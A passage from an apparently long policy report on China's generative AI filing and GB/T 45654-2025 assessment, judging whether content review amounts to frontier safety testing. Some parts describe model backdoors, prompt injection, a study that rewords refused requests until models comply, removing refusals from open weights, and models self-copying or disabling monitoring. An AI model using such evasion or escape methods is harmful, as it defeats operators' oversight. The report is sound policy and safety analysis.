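The wording of the Interim Measures supports Zhang. Article 17 refers to filing, while Article 23 separately covers administrative permits, which a provider must obtain where other laws require them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for services open to the public, because testers have access before release and the company has to keep adjusting its model until they are satisfied. The two scholars may also have been describing different procedures, since Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing quite well.

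Apple's experience is more recent evidence for Sheehan's view. Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, a Russian report that draws on Reuters, says that Apple began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence to the Chinese authorities in early 2025. The authorities suspended the review that June, and the CAC registered the service only in July 2026. Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China*, which also draws on Reuters, calls the registration an approval and says that companies must register such services before offering them to consumers. Apple had much to gain from an early launch, so it is unlikely to have waited if it could simply have notified the regulator.

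Apple's wait of about a year and a half is weak evidence of how strictly the authorities treat Chinese developers. Apple is a foreign company, and the authorities may have had commercial or diplomatic reasons for the delay as well as safety concerns.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can work out how often the authorities turn a service down. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can adjust its model and apply again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer those models to the public.

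The large-model filing therefore seems to be a filing in law that works as a licence in practice for most public services built on new models. This view rests on interviews that are more than two years old, and Bit Wise warned that the procedure changed from month to month. A coalition could reasonably accept that China tests public services before release, but it would be relying on an administrative practice that the CAC could relax without changing the Interim Measures.

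### Filing numbers and the shorter route for applications

The CAC has accepted many more filings since those interviews. The latest official total is 1,245 services filed by 31 October, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026. Earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), from Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a Chinese guide for companies, and from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

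| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – | Bit Wise |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

These figures are for services, not models or companies, as ABC Color points out, so the total of 1,245 does not show how many frontier models the authorities have tested. About a quarter of the filed services are from Beijing.

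The CAC accepted more than two services a day in September and October 2026, which suggests a limit on how thorough the official tests can be. Its provincial offices may share the work, and testers may spend longer on the most capable models. But testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes far more effort than checking its answers to prepared questions, and the authorities could hardly do that for every applicant.

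Application registration, shown in the third column of the table, is a shorter route for companies whose product directly calls a model that has already completed the large-model filing. An example is a travel app that sends customers' questions to another company's chatbot model. The local cyberspace office handles the registration, which covers who runs the application, which model it uses and how the operator manages safety. The office has less to examine because the underlying model already has a filing.

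According to Mondaq's guide, a company can usually stay on the shorter route if it only writes instructions for the model or connects it to a collection of documents. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public normally needs the full filing. A company that retrains a filed model so heavily that it now controls a separate model may also need the full filing. The rules do not say how much retraining requires one, which leaves a gap because modest retraining can weaken a model's safeguards.

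Apple completed a full filing even though its Chinese service uses models from Alibaba and Baidu. In November 2026 it completed another step to extend the service from phones to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The same service went through the filing process again for a new type of device, which suggests that regulators look at the product as well as the model.

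### How the authorities enforce the filing

Enforcement began with small cases. In July 2024 the Chongqing cyberspace authorities summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or a large-model filing, and ordered them to stop, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In 2025 a national campaign against the misuse of AI made unfiled models one of its first targets. By June, during a related clean-up in Shanghai, platforms including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili had removed more than 820,000 pieces of unlawful content and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline.

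Larger companies have also faced enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC had local offices take action against three ByteDance products (the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI) for failing to label AI-generated content properly. The offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and required the company to discipline the staff responsible, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The offices relied partly on the Interim Measures, but the case concerned labelling, not the security assessment.

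The CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications was much bigger. Mondaq reports that in the first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The campaign also covered other violations, so this figure doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. Mondaq also describes a company that believed it had no duties because it only called another company's filed model. Local officials disagreed and made it correct the omission.

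A company that ignores the filing requirement therefore risks losing its service. All of these cases concerned missing paperwork, missing labels or prohibited content. None involved a company that had filed its service but tested it badly, which would better show how seriously the authorities take the quality of assessments.

### Releases that escape the assessment

Internal deployment is the clearest gap. Under Article 2, a developer can use a frontier model inside the company to write software or run experiments without an assessment. Mondaq's guide also interprets the exemption as covering tools open only to a company's own staff. A test before public release would come too late for some risks in the EU Code, including loss of control, which can arise while a developer is still using the model internally. China's separate 2026 rules on AI agents may address part of this gap.

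The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that offers a model only to customers abroad does not need the assessment. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for their Chinese filing. This exemption matters to a coalition because its members would want assurance about the models their own citizens use. For foreign services offered in China, Article 20 lets the CAC have them blocked if they do not follow Chinese rules.

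It is less certain how the requirements apply to products sold only to businesses. Bit Wise concluded that these products faced much lower hurdles than consumer products, but also reported hearing from people in the industry that regulators interpreted "public-facing" broadly and sometimes included enterprise products. Suppliers also have a good commercial reason to file even if the law does not clearly require it, because a business customer that wants to build a public application through the shorter route needs a model that has completed the large-model filing.

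A developer that releases an open-weight model but runs no chatbot or API of its own appears to need no security assessment. The Interim Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a service, and they do not mention publishing weights. The developer might still count as a technology supplier under the deep synthesis rules, which 解 and colleagues say require an algorithm filing from suppliers whose services could influence public opinion. That filing does not involve official testing.

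Many developers publish weights and also run a public chatbot, which needs a large-model filing. But the authorities test the chatbot as a service, possibly with keyword blocking that the downloadable model lacks. If a model has no filed service, whoever later offers it to the public in China must file. By then the weights are available worldwide, and people who run the model privately or serve only customers abroad do not need to file.

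## What the Chinese assessment measures and what counts as a pass

A company that files a chatbot with the CAC must show in a self-assessment report that the service meets official criteria. Most of those criteria are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The official Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists 31 risks, describes tests for them and caps the share of bad answers a model may give.

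TC260 drafted the standard with about 40 organisations, including universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. Some of the companies that have to pass the assessment therefore helped set the pass marks. This is common in standard-setting and probably keeps the tests practical, but those companies had little reason to propose marks they would struggle to meet.

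### A recommended standard for a compulsory filing

The standard is a recommendation, as its GB/T prefix shows, but it supplies the criteria for the compulsory assessment under Article 17. CSET's translation of the introduction refers to the filing only in general terms. Regulators and outside assessors can also use the standard as a reference.

TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) was more direct than the 2025 standard. Providers were to assess their services by its methods when they filed, and to submit the report. They could use a different measure if they explained it in detail and proved that it achieved the same safety effect. The 2025 standard has no such clause, though a company can in principle depart from any recommended standard. In practice, a company that invents its own tests risks delay, because the authorities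 can hold back a filing until they are satisfied.

The figures in the 2025 standard differ in status. The main text contains the 5% limit on bad material in a data source and the 90% pass mark for a model's answers. The sizes of the question banks, the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals are in Appendix B, which is only "for reference". Appendix A, which lists 31 risks, is also only for reference. In the 2024 document, the figures were in the main text and the list of risks was normative, meaning part of the requirements.

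The change may matter little to a company preparing a filing, because the 90% rule refers to both appendices and is hard to apply without them. It matters more to a coalition lawyer, because if the Chinese delegation described the refusal marks as a legal requirement, it would be overstating their status. They are guidance in an appendix to a recommended standard.

### The 31 risks

Appendix A divides the risks into five groups:

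- **Content contrary to core socialist values (eight risks):** inciting subversion of the state; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; and any other content that Chinese laws or administrative regulations prohibit.
- **Discrimination (nine):** discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and any other kind.
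- **Commercial violations (five):** infringing intellectual property, breaching business ethics, disclosing trade secrets, monopolistic or unfair competition, and other violations.
- **Violations of other people's rights (seven):** harming someone's physical or mental health, misusing their likeness, damaging their reputation or their honour, invading their privacy, misusing their personal information, and infringing other rights.
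- **Failures in sensitive services (two):** seriously inaccurate content, and content that contains no serious error but does not help the user. These apply to services such as medical information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure.

CSET's editors described the May 2024 draft, which has the same five groups, as mainly an attempt to stop AI systems producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. That description fits the first group well but the other four less well, since many countries also have laws against discrimination, defamation and misuse of personal data.

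None of the 31 entries names chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Under the standard, an assessor could still mark down bomb-making instructions as a danger to national security, harm to someone's health or another kind of prohibited content, but no question about weapons is required.

Several entries are also very broad. The appendix does not define "harming the national image" or "violation of business ethics", and it leaves each company to write its own procedure and criteria for recognising all 31 risks. Two companies could therefore judge the same answer differently and both comply with the standard.

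### Limits on training data

The assessment starts with a company's training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the company has to check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the material contains illegal or unhealthy information, the company should not collect from that source. It checks each source again after collection and should not train on any that exceeds the limit. "Illegal or unhealthy" mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups.

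The 5% limit determines which sources a company may use, but the company must still filter whatever it collects. If 4% of the posts on an internet forum contain prohibited material, the company may collect from the forum, but it must filter all the posts with keywords, software classifiers, human checks or other methods, and remove the prohibited ones before training.

An assessor then tests the filtered data in two ways. People review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data of each type, and at least 98% must be acceptable. For example, if a company has a million text items, the software would check 100,000 of them, and the data would still pass this test with up to 2,000 unacceptable items. The pass mark may be higher for software because it misses some prohibited material that a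 person would notice.

A company must also have several sources for each language and each type of data. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the State Administration for Market Regulation's text gives no ratio. It needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information. Workers who label the data must pass an exam and may not review their own labels.

### The keyword library and the question banks

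The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering the first two groups of risks. Each of the eight risks in the first group needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums total 2,500, so the company can choose how to distribute the other 7,500. It should update the library at least once a week, which suggests that the drafters expected sensitive terms to change with the news.

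The largest bank of test questions has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Each risk in the first two groups, socialist values and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums come to 1,130 questions, about three-quarters of them in the first two groups. The company can assign the other 870 needed to reach 2,000 as it likes. Some could cover pathogens or hacking, but the standard gives the company no particular reason to include them.

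Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions that the model must answer. These cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refused to discuss China at all would fail. A company with a specialised model may leave irrelevant subjects out of the second bank, but must then include them in the first.

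All three banks must cover every language and every type of output that the service offers, and the company should update them at least monthly. The language requirement is new since 2024. But there is no minimum number of questions for each language, so a company with a Chinese and English chatbot could write nearly all of its questions in Chinese. Coalition members whose citizens would use the English version might want separate results for it.

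### The pass marks

The assessor draws questions at random from the banks and counts the failures. This table gives the minimum sample sizes and pass marks in the 2025 standard. The last column shows how many failures each mark allows.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
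| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

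An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A refusal would normally count as acceptable, so a model that refused everything could score close to 100% on the main test. A company can't pass this way because the assessment also includes questions the model must answer.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before the company's filters change or block anything. This makes the score more useful for open-weight models, which people can run without those filters. A good score is some evidence that the model usually avoids prohibited content without the filters, at least until a user removes its refusal training.

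Each company writes its own questions and scoring criteria, which makes the percentages difficult to compare. The standard does not set the difficulty of the questions or the number of attempts at each one. One company might ask directly for separatist propaganda, while another might hide the request in a story or build up to it over several turns. Both could report 95%, although the second company's model would have done much better.

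Companies may also train their models for the test. The standard suggests making a model safer during training by building a bank of questions that cause it to give risky answers, adjusting the model, and testing it again. It does not require the company to keep that bank separate from the 2,000 questions used in the assessment. If the two overlap, a high score may partly reflect answers the model learned in training. The provincial testers can reduce this problem by asking questions the company has not seen.

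### How a model can fail a whole category and still pass

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, and the standard sets no separate mark for each risk. The following calculations are original to this report and use the standard's minimum figures. They assume that the company builds question banks of the minimum size, the assessor draws the minimum sample at random without repeating a question, and the model makes no mistakes outside the category it fails.

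Suppose that the chatbot company's main bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of which try to make the model incite separatism. The assessor draws 1,000 questions, so about 25 of the 50 will be in the sample. If the model gives an unacceptable answer to all 25 but answers the rest acceptably, it scores 97.5% and passes, because the limit is 100 failures. Even if all 50 were in the sample, the model would score 95% and pass.

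A model that failed every question in two such categories would always pass, since the two contain only 100 questions between them. With three categories, it would average about 75 failures and almost always pass. With four, it would average 100 failures and pass about half the time.

The less prominent categories have even less effect on the result. The seven risks concerning other people's rights need only 20 questions each, or 140 in total, and about 70 of those would be in the sample. A model that violated someone's rights in every one of those answers could therefore almost always pass.

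The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions that the model must refuse concern separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that answers every separatism question will usually pass, because the test allows up to 15 answers. It would fail only if the sample included 16 or more of the 20, which would happen about one time in twenty. The same model could therefore fail every separatism question in both tests and still pass both about 95% of the time.

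The same arithmetic applies to questions that the model must answer. A model that refused every question about Chinese history would usually pass if history had only the minimum of 20 questions. If it also refused every geography question, it would refuse about 24 questions on average and would probably fail.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Real models make mistakes in many categories at once, so a model that failed one category completely would be less likely to pass overall. A company can also write more than the minimum number of questions on a subject. And a model that failed every question about separatism would be unlikely to pass the official testing that precedes acceptance of a filing, because the authorities care a great deal about that subject. The calculations show only that a pass in a company's report does not guarantee acceptable results for each of the 31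 risks.

A sample of 1,000 measures the overall average quite well. If a model would give acceptable answers to 88% of the full bank, it would reach 90% on a random sample fewer than one time in 200. But the average doesn't show which risks the failures involve. It also gives every failure the same weight, so a rude remark about somebody's home region counts as much as an answer that helps a terrorist. A coalition could address both problems by asking for separate results for each risk and setting a higher pass mark for the most serious ones.

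### What counts as an overall pass

Under the 2025 standard, a service either complies or does not comply with each requirement. It complies if it achieves all the expected results for that requirement, apart from a few optional ones. The standard does not explain how to combine these findings into a verdict on the whole service.

TC260's 2024 document required each report to conclude that the service met all, some or none of the requirements. A company that missed a requirement had to explain why. If it had already taken measures, it also had to describe them and its plan for meeting the requirement later. The document did not specify which conclusion was good enough for a filing, so the CAC could have accepted a service that met only some of the requirements or refused one that met them all.

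It was also clearer in 2024 who was responsible for the report. A company could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did its own assessment, at least three responsible people had to sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal review. One person could fill two of these roles if the report explained this. The 2025 standard has no rule on signatures, although the CAC may still require them in the filing papers.

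### Checks on security and updates

The standard covers the security of the model and the software around it as well as content. The company must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure programs whenever it sees a certain phrase. The company must deal with any backdoor it finds, for example by retraining the model or making it forget the backdoor. The 2024 document had no rule on backdoor inspection.

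The company must also audit its development tools and code for security flaws, paying particular attention to open-source components. While the service is running, the company must monitor what users type for malicious inputs, such as injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the model ignore its operator. These rules mostly protect the model from attackers and do not measure how much the model could help someone attack other people's computers.

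After an important update, the company must reassess the service. Companies may therefore have been reassessing revised models without changing their filings, which would help explain why the CAC records so few changes. But the standard does not define "important", and the company organises the reassessment itself, so a coalition could not assume that official testers had seen the version now in use.

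Under Appendix B, the assessor checks most of these security measures by reviewing documents. For the backdoor rule, for instance, the assessor reads the technical plan and the training records to see whether the company has a detection method and has used it. The standard does not specify how to search for a backdoor or how reliable the search must be, so a company with a weak method and good records could meet the requirement. The tests of the model's answers are more demanding in this respect because the assessor must question the model and count the failures.

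The standard also requires providers to have protection suited to the risk when their services are used in critical infrastructure, automatic control or medicine. When a model runs on a phone or another device, the provider must include software that checks the model's output against a keyword list and updates the list when the device is online. Providers must keep their training systems separate from those that serve users, and keep backups so that the service can recover from a failure.

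### The 2024 clause on long-term risks

The 2024 document came closer to the concerns of frontier testers in its general provisions. There, TC260 wrote that providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks that generative AI may pose". It told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

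These are largely the hazards that the EU Code and the Seoul ministers named. The clause shows that the drafters of a Chinese assessment document knew about them by February 2024 and thought providers should consider them, but it is weak evidence that anyone tested for them. The clause was in Chapter 4, and the document's reporting instructions covered only the provisions in Chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore complete the assessment without mentioning weapons or self-copying models. None of the question banks had to cover those subjects either.

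The clause is missing from the 2025 standard. Neither its main sections nor its appendices mention long-term risks, deception of humans, self-copying, malware, or biological or chemical weapons. The closest provisions are the entry on promoting terrorism and the rule on protection in critical infrastructure, but neither requires testing whether a model has a dangerous ability.

The drafters had removed the clause by May 2024, less than three months after the technical document came out. The draft that CSET translated replaced the general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It was open for comment until 22 July (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety*). The final text has neither the clause nor the overview.

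The published texts do not explain the change. The drafters may have thought that an instruction to "pay close attention" was too vague for assessors to apply, or they may have wanted to deal with these hazards elsewhere. They also removed provisions unrelated to long-term risks, including the 2024 document's requirements that companies assess the supply chain for their chips and software, and use only a filed model if they built their service on another company's foundation model. The deletion of the long-term-risk clause is therefore poor evidence that the authorities considered such risks unimportant.

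The 2025 standard does not mention the 2024 document, even in its list of references. It neither expressly repeals the clause nor includes it. If the Chinese delegation cited the clause in support of its application, coalition members could reasonably ask whether the authorities still expect companies to follow it and whether any company has ever submitted test results under it.

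## Whether content review counts as frontier safety testing

The 2025 standard does not require any company to test for weapons development, cyberattack or loss of control. A coalition that wanted only tests for those hazards could therefore reject the Chinese assessment. But a testing condition also concerns who tests which models, at what stage and with what consequences. The Chinese system is stricter than the European rules on one of these points.

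The table compares the assessment with the testing described in the EU Code, because the Code is the most detailed text a coalition could borrow from. The table treats the company's self-assessment and the official testing for the large-model filing as one process.

| Element | What the Chinese assessment provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Services for the mainland public that could influence opinion, whatever the model's capability | Partly met |
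| Hazards | 31 content and service risks, without weapons development, cyberattack or loss of control | Not met |
| Method | Sampled questions, scored by the share of acceptable answers | Not met |
| Stage | Before public release, and again after important updates | Mostly met |
| Who tests | The company, then the authorities, perhaps with outside agencies | Partly met |
| Bad result | The authorities can withhold acceptance until the company adjusts the model | Met for content only |
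| Disclosure | A report to the authorities; a name and filing number for the public | Not met |

### Reasons for the scores

A developer that offers its best model to the public in mainland China through a chatbot has to file. Models used only internally, sold only abroad or, apparently, published as weights without a service are exempt, and these include models that a coalition would care about.

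A company can pass the Chinese assessment without asking its model any questions about pathogens or hacking. The Chinese list comes closest to the EU Code on harmful manipulation, because it includes false and harmful information. But assessors check whether an answer is false or prohibited and do not measure how well the model can change people's minds.

Content review fails as frontier safety testing because the assessor only takes questions from a bank, reads the answers and counts the unacceptable ones. Nobody has to try to elicit the model's strongest performance.

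The assessments score better on stage because the authorities usually test public services before launch, and the company must reassess after an important update. However, the company organises that reassessment itself and is not required to test for hazards during training.

The official testers don't work for the developer, which is an advantage over evaluators the developer hires. But outsiders cannot judge the official testers' skills, and these testers answer to the state that would be applying to join the coalition.

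The assessment is strongest on consequences. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and need not wait for the AI Office's approval, while a Chinese company with a public service generally has to wait for the CAC's. This strength is limited to content, because the assessment produces no finding on dangerous capabilities that could lead the CAC to hold a model back.

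On disclosure, other governments have no right to see more than the public does.

### The answer under each reading

Under the procedural reading, China's assessments would satisfy the testing condition, with qualifications. Article 17 binds every provider within its scope, and the large-model filing in practice requires providers to complete the assessment before launch. Coalition members would have to accept that the timing depends partly on administrative practice and limit the condition to models offered to the public. If the condition covered every frontier model on a member's territory, China would not meet it, because its rules exempt internal development.

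Under the substantive reading, content review clearly does not count as frontier safety testing. A company could get a perfect score on every question without producing any evidence about whether its model can evade its operators, break into a power grid's computers or help somebody make a nerve agent.

The assessments also fail the condition if it requires verifiable results, but China could change this more easily. It could agree to share companies' reports with other members without changing the tests. Members could then check the results of the content review, but they would still have no weapons results to check, so a coalition that also wanted weapons testing would have to ask for it separately.

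### The case for counting the assessment

The Chinese delegation could still make a serious argument that the assessment should count:

1. Chinese law requires companies to test their services.
2. The authorities get access before the public does.
3. They can hold a service back.
4. The same apparatus could carry tests for other hazards.

China therefore has a working system of safety testing, the delegation would conclude, and a coalition should recognise it.

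The legal duty to undergo assessment is a real strength, since the Seoul commitments bind only companies that chose to sign them. The objection is that the duty covers content review, which might improve a model's outputs but does not show whether the model would pass frontier safety testing.

Bit Wise concluded that Chinese regulators get to use generative AI products before release. They do so through test accounts, which give them roughly the same access as a customer. An official with a test account can find out whether a chatbot refuses a question about explosives. To learn what the model could do without its refusals, the official would need a version with fewer safeguards or permission to retrain the model, and the published procedure provides neither.

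The delegation's best point is that regulators can hold a service back, a power many testing schemes lack. Bit Wise suggested they could use it over "content control or other safety issues". There is no public example of the CAC using it over a dangerous capability, but one could exist because the CAC does not publish unsuccessful filings.

The usual remedy, retuning the model and testing it again, is also a poor fit for frontier hazards. Retuning a model until it no longer makes a prohibited statement largely solves that problem. But if a model has expert knowledge of pathogens, retuning may only train it not to reveal that knowledge, and its results would improve in the next round of questions even though it still had the capability.

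### Whether the filing system could carry frontier tests

Several researchers have claimed, independently of any coalition, that the apparatus could be used for other tests. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that a licensing system could become a stronger tool for governing future frontier risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) states that China has built significant capacity to regulate AI, but that few of its laws so far have been aimed at frontier AI.

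*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) gives the most detailed plan. It acknowledges that the current rules mainly target harms from content and security problems, and proposes two additions to the existing filing. First, a company would have to submit a frontier safety policy with its other documents. At a minimum, the policy would name several dangerous-capability thresholds above the current model's level and the safeguards the company would add if a model reached them. Second, the model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risk as well as the tests for the 31 risks already covered. For the catastrophic-risk tests, the government could require developers to run evaluations that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built.

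Geng Hong of Fudan University, who co-wrote the paper, appears to be the Hong Geng listed among the 2025 standard's main drafters, and Fudan was one of the drafting organisations. If they are the same, at least one person who helped write the content tests thinks the same filing could include capability tests.

Zhang and colleagues also read the standard's numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards", which goes too far. The pass marks show that regulators will set a number and make companies meet it, which is useful experience. But they apply to how often a model produces unacceptable output, and a model's capabilities could double without changing that rate.

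So many services file that the authorities would need to select a few models for harder tests. They seem to have considered something similar. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was thinking of sorting models by risk, so that fewer went through the thorough process. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised better standards for "classification and grading", though in the same speech he promised to reduce companies' compliance costs. A higher tier for the most capable models would fit that approach if officials sorted by capability and not only by influence on public opinion.

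Expertise may be harder to supply. Bit Wise found that the CAC alone was responsible for enforcing the large-model filing. The CAC regulates internet content and has little reason to employ virologists, so it would have to bring in other ministries or laboratories. In 2024, a Communist Party decision called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers expected to lead to a national institute that would test frontier models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the China AI Safety and Development Association emerged instead, and it was more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

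Because the plan attaches the new tests to the filing, a developer that never offers its model to the Chinese public would still not have to undergo them. The plan also would not give other governments the results. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that companies auditing their own models may report too little and that government-led systems may become rigid.

The filing's adaptability gives a coalition reason to expect that China could meet a substantive condition fairly quickly if its leaders wanted to, but it does not justify treating the condition as already met. Members would likewise not admit a country without a testing law just because its parliament could pass one.

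### The case against, and the best replies

#### The trigger is public influence

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, says China classifies the risk of AI systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse. That criterion does not identify the models most likely to help someone build a weapon.

China could reply that the criterion covers those models anyway. A company that has spent heavily on a frontier model usually wants the public to use it, and almost any public chatbot could influence opinion. The criterion also does not become outdated the way a computing threshold does.

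This is a good reply about coverage, apart from the exemptions, but it does not address the depth of the test. A regulator can use a capability threshold to identify which models need closer examination, whereas the Chinese trigger subjects a frontier model and a modest companion app to the same test.

#### The hazards are missing from the list

CSET's editors noted that some of the risks in China's 2024 technical document are also familiar abroad, including algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement. These are everyday harms, however, and do not include the severe hazards that the EU Code names.

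The best argument for counting content review as frontier safety testing relies on the review's categories for terrorism, national security and "other content" that Chinese law prohibits. A bomb recipe or a working computer virus would probably fall under at least one of these, so an assessor who found either in an answer could mark the answer unacceptable.

That overlap is narrow. The entry covers the *promotion* of terrorism or extremism, which mostly means advocacy, and a purely technical protocol for growing a pathogen doesn't promote either. One set of sample questions suggests that people close to the drafting understood the category broadly. The researcher Alex Colville reports in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the set treats academic research and public artworks as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. An organisation central to the drafting helped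 write the questions. They were marketed as a supplement to the standard but are not part of it, and companies can write their own.

Even read generously, the list does not cover loss of control, which concerns a model's actions. A model could copy itself to another server or disable its monitoring while giving polite written answers that a content reviewer would have no reason to mark down.

#### The tests sample answers

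A refusal normally counts as a success under the Chinese standard, whereas a tester who is measuring capability has to get past it.

China could fairly reply that refusals matter because most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous lack the skill to get round its safeguards, and a reliable refusal stops them. To make a model refuse separatist propaganda, a company writes test questions, labels good and bad answers, and trains the model on them. It can follow the same steps for questions about nerve agents. Frontier testers also examine safeguards, so a refusal test covers part of their work.

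How much credit this deserves depends on how hard the testers try to elicit harmful answers. The standard, in CSET's translation, requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal and unhealthy output, and to answer all others. A person planning an attack would disguise the request, perhaps as a student's chemistry homework. Read literally, the refusal rule would require the model to answer, although the separate limit on unacceptable content would still apply.

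Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this weakness with political requests. An automated search reworded each refused request up to 64 times. In preliminary results, it got an answer to about three-quarters of the English requests that Chinese-developed models had at first refused. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get round. The figure may differ for weapons requests, but a high refusal rate on plainly worded questions is weak evidence that the refusals will withstand an attack.

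#### An average suits minor harms

A pass mark of 90% makes sense for frequent, small harms, because the average rate is enough for a regulator to judge them. If a chatbot insults people's home regions in 10% of relevant answers and the company reduces this to 5%, it has roughly halved the harm.

With a severe hazard, one success may be enough. Suppose that a model gives usable help with a weapon in a fraction *p* of attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, a user needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. At 5% the user needs 45, and at 1% about 230, which a simple program could run in an afternoon. Reducing *p* from 10% to 1% would therefore be a large measured improvement but would barely delay a determined attacker.

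A defender of the standard could say that no developer can promise zero failures. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) made this point about the April 2023 draft, arguing that techniques to guarantee that a model never produces unwanted output could be many years away, if they ever arrive. A strict reading of the draft would therefore have prevented almost any release. On this view, a percentage reflects what the technology allows. The standard also limits repeated attempts by requiring providers to set rules for suspending users who keep entering illegal or unhealthy requests.

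Both points are fair, but neither requires the authorities to average every risk together. They could keep the 90% pass mark for insults and report results for weapons questions separately, with a much stricter pass mark and many attempts at each question. Suspending users helps only on a service the provider controls, not when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model.

### Four hard cases

#### A model that refuses but still knows

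Suppose the chatbot company's model refuses to explain how to make a virus more transmissible, although it could explain this well. The Chinese assessor would record an acceptable answer. A frontier evaluator using a version without refusals would find that the model has this knowledge, and would then want to know how well the released version's refusals held up against attack.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a model may refuse a request for reasons other than lack of knowledge. They asked four Chinese-developed models to classify political requests instead of helping with them. The three that never refused this task correctly recognised 95.2% of the criticism that did not involve organising anyone, although the same group of models often refused to help write such criticism. This shows that a model can understand a distinction that its refusals ignore, but the study concerned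 politics, so it does not show what the models know about biology.

The virus model could be released under either regime, because the EU Code allows release if safeguards make the risk acceptable. But only the frontier testers would know how much the model's safety depended on those safeguards.

#### An open-weight model

If the company publishes the weights, the Chinese assessment has one advantage, because the 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it. Liu and colleagues explain that every copy of the weights carries the restrictions absorbed into them, but not those in the provider's own service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues which found that the political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on its output.

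Some content controls therefore remain when a model is copied, but a user can remove them by retraining the model to stop refusing, and may need to do so only once before sharing the result. The Chinese assessor does not attempt this. A pass is reasonable evidence of how the published model behaves when unmodified, but poor evidence of how it would behave for a terrorist group with a programmer. The relevant test for that group is what the model can do after its refusals are removed.

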